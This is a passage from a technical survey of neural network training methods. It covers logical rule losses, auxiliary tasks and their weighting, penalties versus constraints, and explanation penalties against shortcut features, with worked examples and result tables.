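| Clothing, no rule | 87.4 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| Clothing, DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| Clothing, STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| Clothing, QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Digits, no rule | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Digits, DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
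| Digits, product fuzzy logic | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Digits, QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

With QLL, the network was proven to satisfy the rules in far more cases, but its accuracy was about two points lower. The results for digits varied a lot between runs, and QLL's 46% had a standard deviation of 23 points.

The attack overstates how well the fuzzy logic works. It found violations for only about 6% of the digits, while the verifier found them for more than 99% of its sample. A likely reason is that the loss is flat wherever the rule holds, so its gradient does not guide the attack to nearby violations. The search used in training has the same weakness, and training may make violations harder for that search to find without removing them.

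QLL was not clearly better on every rule. When the score of the true class had to stay above a fixed threshold, STL and QLL both reached 93.4% proven obedience, and DL2 reached 24.2%. That rule contains no "and" or "or", so the advantage over DL2 must come from continuing to train after the rule holds. On photographs of dice, where a network must never report two opposite faces together, QLL reached 14.7% and ordinary training 6.2%, with large variation between runs. All four fuzzy logics scored slightly below ordinary training. Flinkow and colleagues developed QLL themselves. They describe their experiments as purely demonstrative because the networks and data sets are small, and they did not test semantic loss.

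### Obeying a rule without learning the concept

Even a network proven to obey a rule may not have learned what the rule is about. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, describe a digit classifier that has no labels for the digit 6. Instead, it gets the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. The "if" part is then always false, and the network learns nothing about sixes.

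In another of their examples, the network trains on pairs of digits labeled only with their sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 still gets every sum right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2 works too.

Takemura and Inoue report that such mistakes become much rarer if each output of the network corresponds to exactly one logical statement. However, their encoding of the sums requires the first digit to be 2 and the second to be 3 when the total is 5. This gives the network more information than the sum does and nearly labels the digits, so it may explain part of the improvement.

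### What a penalty changes, and what enforcement changes

Designers can also enforce a rule without changing training, by removing the forbidden answers when the network makes a prediction. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) compares this with training with a penalty, which minimises R + λV. Here R is the network's expected error and V is its violation, the average probability it gives to forbidden answers.

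The penalty reduces the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's error on its training examples and on new ones. If some available network never breaks the rule, the network that minimises R + λV has a violation V of at most 1/λ. Training therefore selects from fewer networks and is less likely to find one that fits the training labels by luck. Unlabelled data are enough to identify the networks that break the rule. In the credit card experiment, the monotonicity hint reduced the gap from 9.4 percentage points to 3.1, which is consistent with this explanation.

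The cost is a bias towards networks that obey the rule but make more errors. Let f₀ be the network with the lowest error and f_λ the one that minimises the penalised total. By definition, f_λ has a total no higher than that of f₀:

R(f_λ) + λV(f_λ) ≤ R(f₀) + λV(f₀)

The penalty therefore raises the error by at most λ times the difference between f₀'s violation of the rule and the lowest violation any network can achieve. If f₀ already achieves that minimum, the penalty introduces no bias.

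Even a correct rule can reduce accuracy if its penalty is weighted too heavily. Suppose the loss is the error rate plus λ times the rate of forbidden answers. Network A is wrong 10% of the time, and all its wrong answers are forbidden. Network B is wrong 12% of the time but never gives a forbidden answer. The losses are 0.10 + 0.10λ for A and 0.12 for B, so any λ above 0.2 selects B, the less accurate network.

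Enforcing the rule at prediction time favours A instead. Removing the forbidden answers changes A's answer in the 10% of cases where it was wrong. If half of the new answers are right, A's error falls to 5%, while B's stays at 12%. The network that is best on its own is therefore not always the best with enforcement.

Wang and colleagues show exactly how much enforcing a rule that is always correct reduces the loss. Suppose a network gives probability 0.5 to a forbidden answer, 0.3 to the correct one and 0.2 to another permitted one. Removing the forbidden answer and rescaling the rest raises the correct answer's probability to 0.6. The cross-entropy loss falls from 1.20 to 0.51, and the difference of 0.69 equals the semantic loss, −log 0.5. If the rule is also enforced this way during training, probability on forbidden answers does not increase the loss, because it is removed before the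 loss is calculated. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss minus the semantic loss, whereas using the semantic loss as a penalty would add it.

Many rules have exceptions, and strict enforcement makes every exception an error. A softer version lowers the scores of forbidden answers by a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues prove that some amount will reduce the cross-entropy if, and only if, the network breaks the rule more often than the correct answers do. If 5% of correct answers are exceptions, enforcement can help a network that breaks the rule 8% of the time but not one that breaks it 3% of the time. Training with a strong penalty can reduce violations so much that later enforcement no longer helps. In this example, that is certain to happen once the penalty's weight, λ, reaches 20, provided that some network could obey the rule perfectly. The theory covers classifiers that choose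 one answer from a list, and they leave more complex outputs to future work.

Rules can also be built into the network itself. *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2024) describes a network that assigns probabilities only to combinations of facts that the rules permit. In one example, a bird belongs to one of two woodpecker species and has one of two head colours and one of three bill shapes, which makes 12 combinations. A rule assigns birds with a red head and one of two particular bill shapes to the red-headed species, which excludes two combinations. The network spreads its probability over the other ten, so it cannot break the rule, whatever its weights. However, the number of combinations multiplies with every new fact, and twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million. The paper therefore also describes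 the permitted probabilities by inequalities, which can be far fewer than the combinations.

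## When does an extra task or penalty help, and how should it be weighted?

An auxiliary task trains the network to produce a second output, without directly constraining the main one. It helps only if learning the second output improves features that the main output also uses.

### How one task shapes another's features

Suppose a hidden layer computes a feature h from the input. The main output multiplies h by a weight v, the auxiliary output multiplies it by a weight u, and both add contributions from other features. Let e and e′ be the errors of the two outputs (prediction minus label). With squared losses, the slope of the total loss with respect to h is

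2ev + 2λe′u

Training passes this slope back to the weights that compute h. If v is close to zero, the main task hardly affects h, but the auxiliary task can still make h a useful feature. Training can then increase v so that the main output starts using h. After training, designers can discard the auxiliary output and keep the features.

Caruana and de Sa (1996), in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, built a small problem that shows this. A network had to compute a smooth function of A + B, where A and B are numbers between −5 and 5. It received each number as a ten-digit binary code, so it first had to learn to decode them. The researchers could also use a second quantity, the same function of A − B, as either an extra input or an extra output. For random A and B, the difference has almost no correlation with the sum, so this second quantity is of little use as an input. But to predict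 it as an output, the network has to decode A and B, which the main task also requires.

With 50 training examples, the average test error over 50 trials was 0.0648 without the extra quantity, 0.0647 with it as an input and 0.0631 with it as an output. Using it as an output reduced the error by only about 2.6%, but the improvement is statistically significant. It is also surprising, because the network with the extra output had less information at test time than the network with the extra input.

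Noise can also affect whether a feature is more useful as an input or an output. Caruana and de Sa found that noisy copies of A and B helped more as inputs when the noise was low and more as outputs when it was high. A network given a noisy input comes to rely on it instead of learning to decode the clean inputs, and the noise carries over into its answer. When the noisy copy is an output, the network learns a smooth average through the noise. With very noisy extra inputs, the network did worse than with no extra features, which never happened with noisy outputs. Caruana and de Sa use this to explain an earlier result on predicting pneumonia risk when some laboratory tests would not be available for future patients. Using the test results as extra outputs had worked better than using predictions of them as extra inputs.

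### Reconstructing the input

Caruana and de Sa chose extra outputs they knew to be relevant. Reproducing the input from the hidden layer is a more general auxiliary task and needs no additional labels. Le, Patterson and White (2018), in *Supervised autoencoders*, studied networks that do this while also predicting the main answer.

For linear networks, the extra task provably makes training stable. Replacing one of t training examples changes the loss on a new input by at most an amount proportional to 1/t, which limits the generalisation gap. A ridge penalty gives a similar guarantee, but by shrinking all the weights. The proof assumes, among other things, that a small subset of the training inputs represents the rest well.

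A network can have a small gap between its errors on training data and new data and still have a large error on both. Suppose an input has two independent features, x₁ with variance 4 and x₂ with variance 1. A linear network must predict x₂ as its main task and reconstruct both features as an extra task, with the reconstruction loss weighted by λ. Its hidden layer holds only one number. If that number is x₂, the main loss is 0, but the network cannot reconstruct x₁, so the reconstruction loss is 4. If it is x₁, both losses are 1. The totals are 4λ and 1 + λ, so for any λ above 1/3, training discards the only feature the main task needs. A hidden layer with room for two numbers could keep both features, which would remove the conflict.

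The experiments show a similar dependence on size. On a collection of small greyscale photographs, reconstruction reduced accuracy when the hidden layer was small and raised it by about two points when the layer was large. These results contradict Le and colleagues' conclusion that reconstruction never harms performance. The largest gain in their experiments was on recordings of spoken vowels, where accuracy rose from about 75% to 92% for one type of network. On handwritten digits and particle-physics data, most of the differences were small.

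### Predicting explanations

Reconstruction trains a network to encode every part of the input, whether or not it matters for the task. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) compared it with an auxiliary task that focused on the relevant parts. They trained agents, networks that choose actions and learn from rewards, to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. One object might be the only green one, while its shape, texture and size each matched another object's. The agents therefore had to compare all four objects along every dimension.

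During training, the agents had to predict, as an extra output, short sentences supplied by a program. These described the relevant properties of an object or explained why a choice was right or wrong. In a two-dimensional version of the room, agents with this task succeeded more than 90% of the time. Agents without it mostly learned to use position and colour, and succeeded only when one of these was the relevant dimension. Both groups also had to reconstruct the image, so reconstruction alone was not enough to teach the comparison. Agents that predicted explanations without reconstructing the image still did well.

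Providing the sentences as inputs did not help, which fits Caruana and de Sa's finding. The content of the sentences also mattered. Sentences about what the agent had just done helped much more than ones about other objects in the room, and ones drawn at random from other rooms did not help.

Another experiment used explanations to resolve an ambiguity in the rewards. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three. In testing, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations favoured colour. With the same rewards, agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one feature chose the object unique in that feature more than 85% of the time.

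A program that knew the solution wrote these explanations for each action, and they were always correct. People's explanations would be less consistent and more expensive. Lampinen and colleagues also cite Hase and Bansal, who found no improvement from using explanations as targets on language tasks.

### When the gradients conflict

Tasks that share features can also interfere with each other. Let g₁ be the gradient of the main loss and g₂ the gradient of the auxiliary loss, both with respect to the shared weights. A small step of size η that reduces the auxiliary loss changes the main loss by approximately

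−η(g₁·g₂)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, g₁·g₂ is negative and the main loss rises. Researchers usually report the cosine similarity, which is g₁·g₂ divided by the product of the gradients' lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

For example, let the main gradient g₁ be (1, 0) and the auxiliary gradient g₂ be (−2, 1). With λ = 1, the combined gradient is (−1, 1), and a descent step with learning rate η increases the main loss by about η because the first component of g₂ outweighs that of g₁. With any λ below 0.5, the main loss falls instead.

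Designers can also change the gradients. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives the formula for PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, g₂ becomes (0, 1) and g₁ becomes (0.2, 0.4). Their average is (0.1, 0.7), and a small step in the opposite direction reduces both losses. However, PCGrad treats the two tasks as equally important. If only the main task matters, there is no reason to weaken its gradient to help the auxiliary task.

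Gradient-similarity weighting, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the auxiliary gradient only when its cosine similarity with the main gradient is positive. One version also scales the auxiliary gradient by the similarity. Both versions prevent the auxiliary task from directly opposing the main one, but only on the training data and for the current step. Near the end of training, the main gradient is close to zero, so its direction is a poor guide to whether the auxiliary task will improve performance on new data.

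### Learning how to combine the losses

Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, judge an auxiliary task by its effect on held-out examples. Suppose a network has finished training on the main task alone, and the designers then add an auxiliary loss with a very small λ. The main loss on the held-out examples changes, per unit of λ, by

−g_A·(H⁻¹g₂)

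Here g_A is the gradient of the main loss on the held-out examples, g₂ is the gradient of the auxiliary loss on the training examples, and H is a matrix of the training loss's curvatures. When H is diagonal, multiplying g₂ by H⁻¹ divides each entry by the curvature for that weight. If the curvature is high, changing the weight sharply raises the main task's loss, so the auxiliary task can barely move it.

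Suppose g_A is (1, 1), g₂ is (−2, 1), and the curvatures are 10 and 1. The dot product of the two gradients is −1, so a rule based on its sign would reject the auxiliary task. But dividing g₂ by the curvatures gives (−0.2, 1), whose dot product with g_A is 0.8. The held-out loss therefore falls by 0.8 per unit of λ, which means the auxiliary task helps.

Their method, AuxiLearn, sets aside part of the training data and uses a second, small network to combine the losses. The main network trains on the combined loss. At regular intervals, AuxiLearn adjusts the small network to reduce the main loss on the held-out data, using an approximation of the formula above. The combination need not be a weighted sum, so a loss can count for more on some examples than on others.

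They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, with the prediction of 312 visual attributes, such as head colour, as auxiliary tasks. Every photograph had attribute labels, but only five or ten per species had a species label. These are the accuracies for the species:

| Method | 5 labels per species (%) | 10 labels per species (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Species only | 35.5 | 54.8 |
| All losses, equal weights | 41.5 | 55.4 |
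| Gradient similarity | 42.6 | 55.7 |
| AuxiLearn, weighted sum | 41.7 | 54.8 |
| AuxiLearn, weighted sum from a deep network | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| AuxiLearn, non-linear combination | 47.1 | 59.0 |

Adding the auxiliary tasks with equal weights gave about half of the total gain with five labels but barely helped with ten, so the attributes helped more when species labels were scarce. Learning the weights with a single layer did no better than equal weights, but learning them with a deep linear network did clearly better. Both can represent the same weighted sums, so part of AuxiLearn's advantage comes from how easily the weights train. The comparison did not include tuned fixed weights, which would have been impractical to find by trial and error for 312 tasks.

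A flexible combination of losses can overfit the held-out data used to choose it. Navon and colleagues give the example of an auxiliary loss (φ − W)², which pulls the main network's weight W towards an adjustable number φ. Choosing φ on the held-out data then amounts to training W on that data, so it can no longer be used to test whether the network generalises.

### Are tuned fixed weights enough?

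Researchers disagree about whether specialised multi-task optimisers are worth their added complexity. Most of the evidence comes from multi-task learning, where every task matters, rather than from auxiliary tasks. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding up the losses matched or outperformed complex optimisers, as long as the network had standard regularisation. They suggest that many of these optimisers work partly as regularisers. In the same year, Xin and colleagues argued that different fixed weights produce a range of trade-offs between tasks, and that a specialised optimiser just finds one of them.

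Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, tested both claims on harder problems. They compared equal weights with methods that adjust the weights or gradients during training. They also took the values at which an adaptive method's weights had settled, and trained new networks with those values fixed from the start. The scores are average changes in performance relative to training a separate network for each task:

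| Problem | Equal weights (%) | Fixed weights from an adaptive method (%) | Best adaptive method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: classify one, reconstruct another | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Molecules, 11 properties | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

Equal weights did much worse on all three problems, but the fixed weights came close to the best adaptive method. Most of the benefit therefore came from having suitable weights rather than from changing them during training. But good fixed weights can be hard to find. For the molecules, one set taken from an adaptive run gave scores between about −50% and −95%, depending on the run.

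On the molecules, even the best method did far worse than separate networks, so sharing features can be a mistake however well designers weight the tasks. The street scenes were easier with only two tasks, and equal weights then did about as well as the alternatives.

Gama and Grassi attribute these differences to interference, which they measure by the average cosine similarity between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. It was about 0.7 for the easy two-task problems, 0.45 for street scenes with three tasks and 0.3 for the molecules. But gradients of equal length at right angles to each other would give 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. Much of the decline could therefore reflect the number of tasks rather than gradients opposing each other.

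Later publications still differ on whether specialised weighting methods help. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large studies in which fixed weights matched or beat other methods. It treats finding those weights efficiently as the main open problem and proposes to do so within a single training run. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) maintains that methods which use only the loss values often do worse than those which use gradients. By contrast, *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) recommends random weights as a baseline because they can match many specialised weighting schemes. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (October 2026) notes that conflicts do not always arise and that methods for resolving them can even reduce performance.

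None of this settles the question for auxiliary objectives, which Gama and Grassi say they did not consider. Auxiliary objectives are easier in one respect, because only the main task's performance counts. Designers with one auxiliary loss can test five values of λ in five training runs, so they have little reason to use a complicated optimiser. With four auxiliary losses, trying every combination of five values takes 625 runs, and an adaptive or learned weighting becomes more attractive.

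### Penalties and constraints

Sometimes designers know how far a network may violate a requirement, but not which λ will achieve it. Suppose they want to minimise (w − 2)², subject to the constraint that w is at most 1. The solution is w = 1. They could penalise the squared violation:

(w − 2)² + λ·max(0, w − 1)²

The minimum is at w = (2 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 1.5 for λ = 1, 1.1 for λ = 9 and 1.01 for λ = 99. The violation shrinks as λ grows, but no finite λ removes it, because the penalty's slope goes to zero as w approaches 1.

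A Lagrange multiplier, μ, instead multiplies the constraint itself:

(w − 2)² + μ(w − 1)

For a given μ, the minimum is at w = 2 − μ/2, so a multiplier of 2 gives exactly 1. The program can find this value by raising μ while w is too large and lowering it when w is below the limit:

new μ = max(0, μ + η(w − 1))

If μ starts at 0 and the step size η is 1, minimising over w for each value of μ gives w = 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, halving its distance from 1 each time. For a neural network, the program would usually alternate between one gradient step on the weights and one update of the multiplier.

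Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, recommend this approach for non-negotiable requirements. They criticise the common practice of choosing μ in advance and never changing it. In the example, μ = 1 gives 1.5, which breaks the constraint, and μ = 3 gives 0.5, which is stricter than necessary. They don't object to penalties on the squared violation, which they regard as a sound, classical way to approach a constraint.

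One of the three arguments Ramirez and colleagues make is that a fixed coefficient sets how the penalty trades off against the main loss, rather than the level the constrained quantity reaches, so finding an acceptable value can take many training runs. In one test, where a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, they tried 20 coefficients across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. When they used a multiplier instead, 15 of the same 20 numbers worked as its step size η. The resulting classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest to the target, and training took about 5% longer. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably find a suitable coefficient.

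For some problems, no fixed penalty coefficient works. Suppose the aim is to choose an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is 30 degrees. Minimising cos x + c·sin x instead gives 90 degrees when c is below 1 and 0 degrees when c is above 1, so no value of c gives 30. Neural network training can have the same problem, and designers cannot easily check for it in advance. The simple multiplier update doesn't converge on the cosine example either, and Ramirez and colleagues had to use a damped version.

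The last argument for constraints over fixed penalties is accountability. If a classifier must show no gap between two groups of people, writing that requirement as a constraint makes the limit explicit, so anyone can check it. With a fixed penalty, someone can relax the requirement by lowering a coefficient, and the change looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues also discuss the case for penalties, which are simpler, fit into ordinary training code, and often give acceptable results with moderate tuning. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, particularly when the violation is estimated from small batches. Meeting a constraint on the training data also doesn't ensure that the network meets it on new data, though penalties have the same weakness. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often more natural for a preference with no clear threshold.

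Many auxiliary objectives in the earlier examples are preferences of this kind. Pedestrians' movements are only roughly the same in all directions, and nobody knows how much asymmetry to allow, so a constraint would only replace the choice of λ with the choice of a limit. A constraint is more useful when the limit has a meaning of its own. InstaAug, which learns how widely to transform each picture, works somewhat like a constrained method, since it adjusts λ to keep the variety of transformations between two limits.

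### Choosing λ when the validation data share the shortcut

Designers usually choose λ by training with several values and comparing the networks on validation data held out from training. This fails when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. In Lampinen and colleagues' ambiguous task, agents that relied on colour, shape or texture would all earn full rewards in new rooms of the same type as the training rooms, so designers could not use validation to tell which explanations had the intended effect.

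Validation can also favour the wrong network. In both training environments of the coloured-digit task, a network that classifies by colour scores higher than one that recognises the digits, so designers who validated on held-out images from those environments would choose little or no penalty.

The best remedy is a validation set in which the shortcut fails. If the data come from several hospitals, designers can train on all but one, validate on the remaining one, and repeat for each hospital. They can also alter existing examples, for instance by replacing one hospital's marker in the X-rays with another's. Neither method guarantees that the chosen λ will work well for a new hospital that differs in some other way.

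Without such data, designers can measure the property the auxiliary loss is meant to produce, such as how much the output changes when the marker changes. This requires no labels. They can then increase λ until the change is acceptably small. They also need to check accuracy on ordinary validation data to rule out collapse, though they should expect accuracy to drop somewhat if the shortcut predicts the validation labels, as asthma did in the pneumonia records.

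Choosing λ on the shifted test data inflates the reported gain, partly through chance. Suppose a method has a true accuracy of 70% for each of 20 values of λ, and the test set contains 500 images. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about two points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 results will be about 3.8 points too high on average. A method with no benefit would therefore appear to improve accuracy by almost four points over a single run of ordinary training. In practice, the inflation is smaller because all the networks are tested on the same images, so their errors are partly shared.

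A larger test set reduces sampling error but not the variation between training runs. Copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed scored differently on pixelated photographs, so picking the best of many runs would produce an apparent gain on those images.

Tuning on the test data also adapts λ to one shift. If colour is reversed in the test images, the search will favour whichever λ suits reversed colours, but designers would not know a real future shift in advance. It is fairer to choose λ on one shifted data set and report the accuracy on another, with as many trials for ordinary training as for the new method.

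## Does penalising a model's explanations improve its generalisation?

A radiologist can mark the pixels showing a hospital's metal token in an image as irrelevant. Designers can use this knowledge in training by computing attributions, which measure how much the network relies on each pixel, and adding a loss for any attribution that falls on the marked pixels. Since 2017, experiments have found large gains from this penalty when a known shortcut fails in testing, but small gains or losses when the test data resemble the training data.

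### Penalising slopes in irrelevant places

Ross and colleagues use the input gradient as their attribution, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input feature. An annotator gives each training example a mask that marks its irrelevant features. The loss is

task loss + λ₁ × sum over marked features of (slope of the summed log probabilities)² + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

The loss does not reward large input gradients for relevant features, because nobody knows how large they should be. For example, brightening one pixel of a clearly written 7 should hardly change the model's prediction, even though the pixel is part of the digit.

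The logarithms keep the penalty active when the network is confident. Suppose there are two classes, and each unit of a feature raises the log-odds by 1. At a probability of 0.99, the slope of the probability is only 0.0099, so a penalty on it would almost vanish even though the network relies on the feature. The sum of the two log probabilities has a slope of −0.98.

The main test used the digits with grey patches in their corners, on which an ordinary network scored 55%. When the masks covered the patches, the same kind of network scored 96%, matching its accuracy on digits without patches. Another test joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of tumours, so that both predicted the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but barely changed the accuracy of a network trained with the penalty.

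These early results come from small networks, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. The researchers had also planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew exactly what to mask.

When nobody knows the shortcut, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of networks. After each round, the program marks the features with the largest slopes and penalises them in the next, which forces the new network to find another rule. One round was enough to recover normal accuracy on the digits with patches, but by the last round some networks had started to use the patches again. A person still has to inspect the networks and decide which rule is right.

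### Fewer candidate functions

In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) explain why such penalties might reduce the number of labels a network needs. They treat an explanation as a constraint on the functions that training can choose from, such as a requirement that the input gradient be close to a given direction. Their method measures how much functions violate the constraint on k examples, which need no labels. Among the functions whose average violation is at most a threshold τ, it picks the one with the lowest error on n labelled examples.

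Their bound on the error of the chosen function h holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2Rₙ(H′) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n)

Here H′ is the set of functions whose expected violation is at most τ + ε, and h* is the best function whose expected violation is at most τ − ε. The margin ε allows for the error from measuring the violation on only k examples. Rₙ(H′) is the Rademacher complexity of H′, which measures how well its functions can match random labels on n examples. The higher it is, the greater the risk of fitting the training labels by luck.

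Without the constraint, the bound has nearly the same form, but h* is the best function in the full set, and the complexity term covers that whole set. The constraint therefore lowers the complexity term, which reflects variance. It can also raise the first term, which reflects bias, because training can no longer choose the best function if that function violates the constraint. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off for penalties on rule violations.

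The reduction can be large for linear models. Suppose there are 100 features, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the constraint keeps the weights within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of a known direction. Pukdee and colleagues' formula then puts the complexity at about 21% of its usual bound. Since this term shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, ordinary training would need about 22 times as many labels to reduce it as much.

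The theorem assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't explain the improvement on the digits with patches. There, the constraint helped because it excluded a rule that worked on the training data but not on the test data.

In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues used a randomly generated two-layer network as the true function. They provided that function's exact input gradient at 20 points, 1,000 unlabelled inputs and a varying number of labels. They compared a direct penalty for violating the gradient constraint with a method that alternates between two steps. It first trains a teacher network that stays close to the current network but obeys the constraint, then trains the current network on the labels and the teacher's outputs. The alternating method had the lowest error when labels were scarce. With enough labels, self-training, which ignores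 the gradients and uses the network's own predictions as extra labels, did equally well.

The direct penalty was worse at making the network satisfy the constraint on new inputs. A low penalty at the annotated points did not ensure the right slopes elsewhere.

### Flat at the examples, steep between them

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that penalising slopes has a general weakness. A function can be flat at every training example and still depend on the irrelevant feature.

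For example, suppose a shortcut feature x₂ is always 0 or 1 in training and always equals the label. Consider the function

f = 3x₂² − 2x₂³

The function 3x₂² − 2x₂³ outputs 0 at x₂ = 0 and 1 at x₂ = 1, so it fits every label. Its slope, 6x₂(1 − x₂), is zero at both points, so the penalty is also zero. Yet the output depends entirely on the shortcut, x₂, because the function rises between the training values, with a slope of 1.5 halfway.

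A function that rises from 0 to 1 over this distance and is level at both ends must have a curvature of at least 4 somewhere. Designers could therefore rule out such functions by smoothing the whole network, for instance with a strong ridge penalty on the weights (weight decay), but this would also limit how sharply the output can respond to the relevant features.

Heo and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes, which have an explicit setting for smoothness. Even when the slope with respect to the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature still changes the output, by an amount that depends on the model's smoothness. They also trained a small network to classify points in a plane, where only the horizontal position mattered. With the slope penalty alone, the boundary between the classes was vertical near the training points but curved overall.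 It became straight only when they added strong weight decay.

### Training on altered irrelevant features

Their alternative is to change the marked features and train the network to keep giving the right answer. This is data augmentation restricted to the mask. In the example above, the program might change x₂ from 0 to 0.5 and keep the label 0. There f outputs 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25, so training now penalises the shortcut.

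Heo and colleagues tried three ways to choose how to alter the marked features. The simplest adds random noise. A stronger version uses the gradient to search for the alteration that raises the loss most. The last version computes a range that must contain the output for every permitted alteration, and trains on the worst case in that range. Heo and colleagues recommend this last version only for small networks.

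Random noise works poorly when many features are irrelevant. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the correct answer in training, and one relevant feature equals it with a noise variance of 1/K. The program adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. Each one is now a poor guide, but the noise largely cancels in their average, which has a variance of only 1/D. The best linear model weights the average and the relevant feature according to their precision, so the relevant feature gets a weight of

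K/(K + D)

With K = 10 and D = 90, its weight is 0.1, and the irrelevant features share the other 0.9. A worst-case search can in principle avoid this cancellation by pushing all the features in the same direction, but the search becomes harder as the number of features grows.

A slope penalty helps here because it acts directly on every irrelevant weight. In this linear example, a penalty strength of λ = 99 raises the relevant feature's weight from 0.1 to 0.92. Noise with a variance of 100 would have the same effect, which fits Bishop's result that noise acts like a penalty on slopes. The two methods differ for non-linear networks, and Heo and colleagues combined them.

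They tested the methods on three image collections. In the first, each image contains a digit on one side and a simple decoy that reveals the label on the other. In the second, leaves are healthy or diseased, and the background gives clues to the answer. The third contains skin lesions, where about half of the harmless ones appear with a coloured patch. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group of images the network handles worst:

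| Training | Digits (%) | Leaves (%) | Skin lesions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Slope penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Search and slope penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The combination did far better on the digits, where half of every image is irrelevant, as the analysis of many features would predict. On the leaves and lesions, it did about as well as the search alone or slightly better.

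These tests favour the methods in two ways. For the digits, the researchers chose the settings using validation images in which the decoy contradicted the label, so they tuned the networks for the shift in the test. For the leaves, they had no pictures from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour. Any method that makes a network ignore the background should do well on these.

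Worst-group accuracy does not show that removing the shortcut also made the network miss more skin cancers. The ordinary network recognised 79.6% of the cancers, but only 55.9% of the harmless lesions without a patch. These figures were more balanced with the slope penalty (63.2% and 67.1%) and with the combined method (70.4% and 69.6%). The ordinary network probably treated the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, so it caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms.

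### Penalising the steepest nearby slope

A method from 2025 addresses the flatness problem within the slope penalty itself. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest slope that occurs anywhere within a distance ε of the training example when the marked features change:

task loss + λ × maximum over permitted changes of (size of the slopes at the marked features)

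In the cubic function example, the slope is zero at x₂ = 0 but 0.54 at x₂ = 0.1, so the penalty is no longer zero when ε = 0.1.

Finding the true maximum is impractical for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, by a gradient search, or by computing an upper bound. They compared these versions with earlier methods, using the original digits with corner patches and the same sources of leaves and skin lesions. These are worst-group accuracies:

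| Training | Digits (%) | Leaves (%) | Skin lesions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Slope penalty | 85.4 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| Slope penalty and altered features (bound) | 88.1 | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| Steepest slope, sampled | 88.9 | 66.5 | 78.2 |
| Steepest slope, searched | 89.5 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| Steepest slope, bounded | 94.7 | 82.3 | 71.5 |

The bounded version beat the earlier methods on all three datasets, but its lead over the best of them on skin lesions was much smaller than the variation between runs. The sampled version was best on the lesions but poor on the leaves, where its standard deviation was 29 points. The study reports no results for the bounded version on its larger pretrained networks, ResNet-18 for photographs and BERT for text. On film reviews with a planted word that revealed the label, the searched version had an average accuracy of 86.8%, compared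 with 71.4% for the plain slope penalty and 50.0% for ordinary training.

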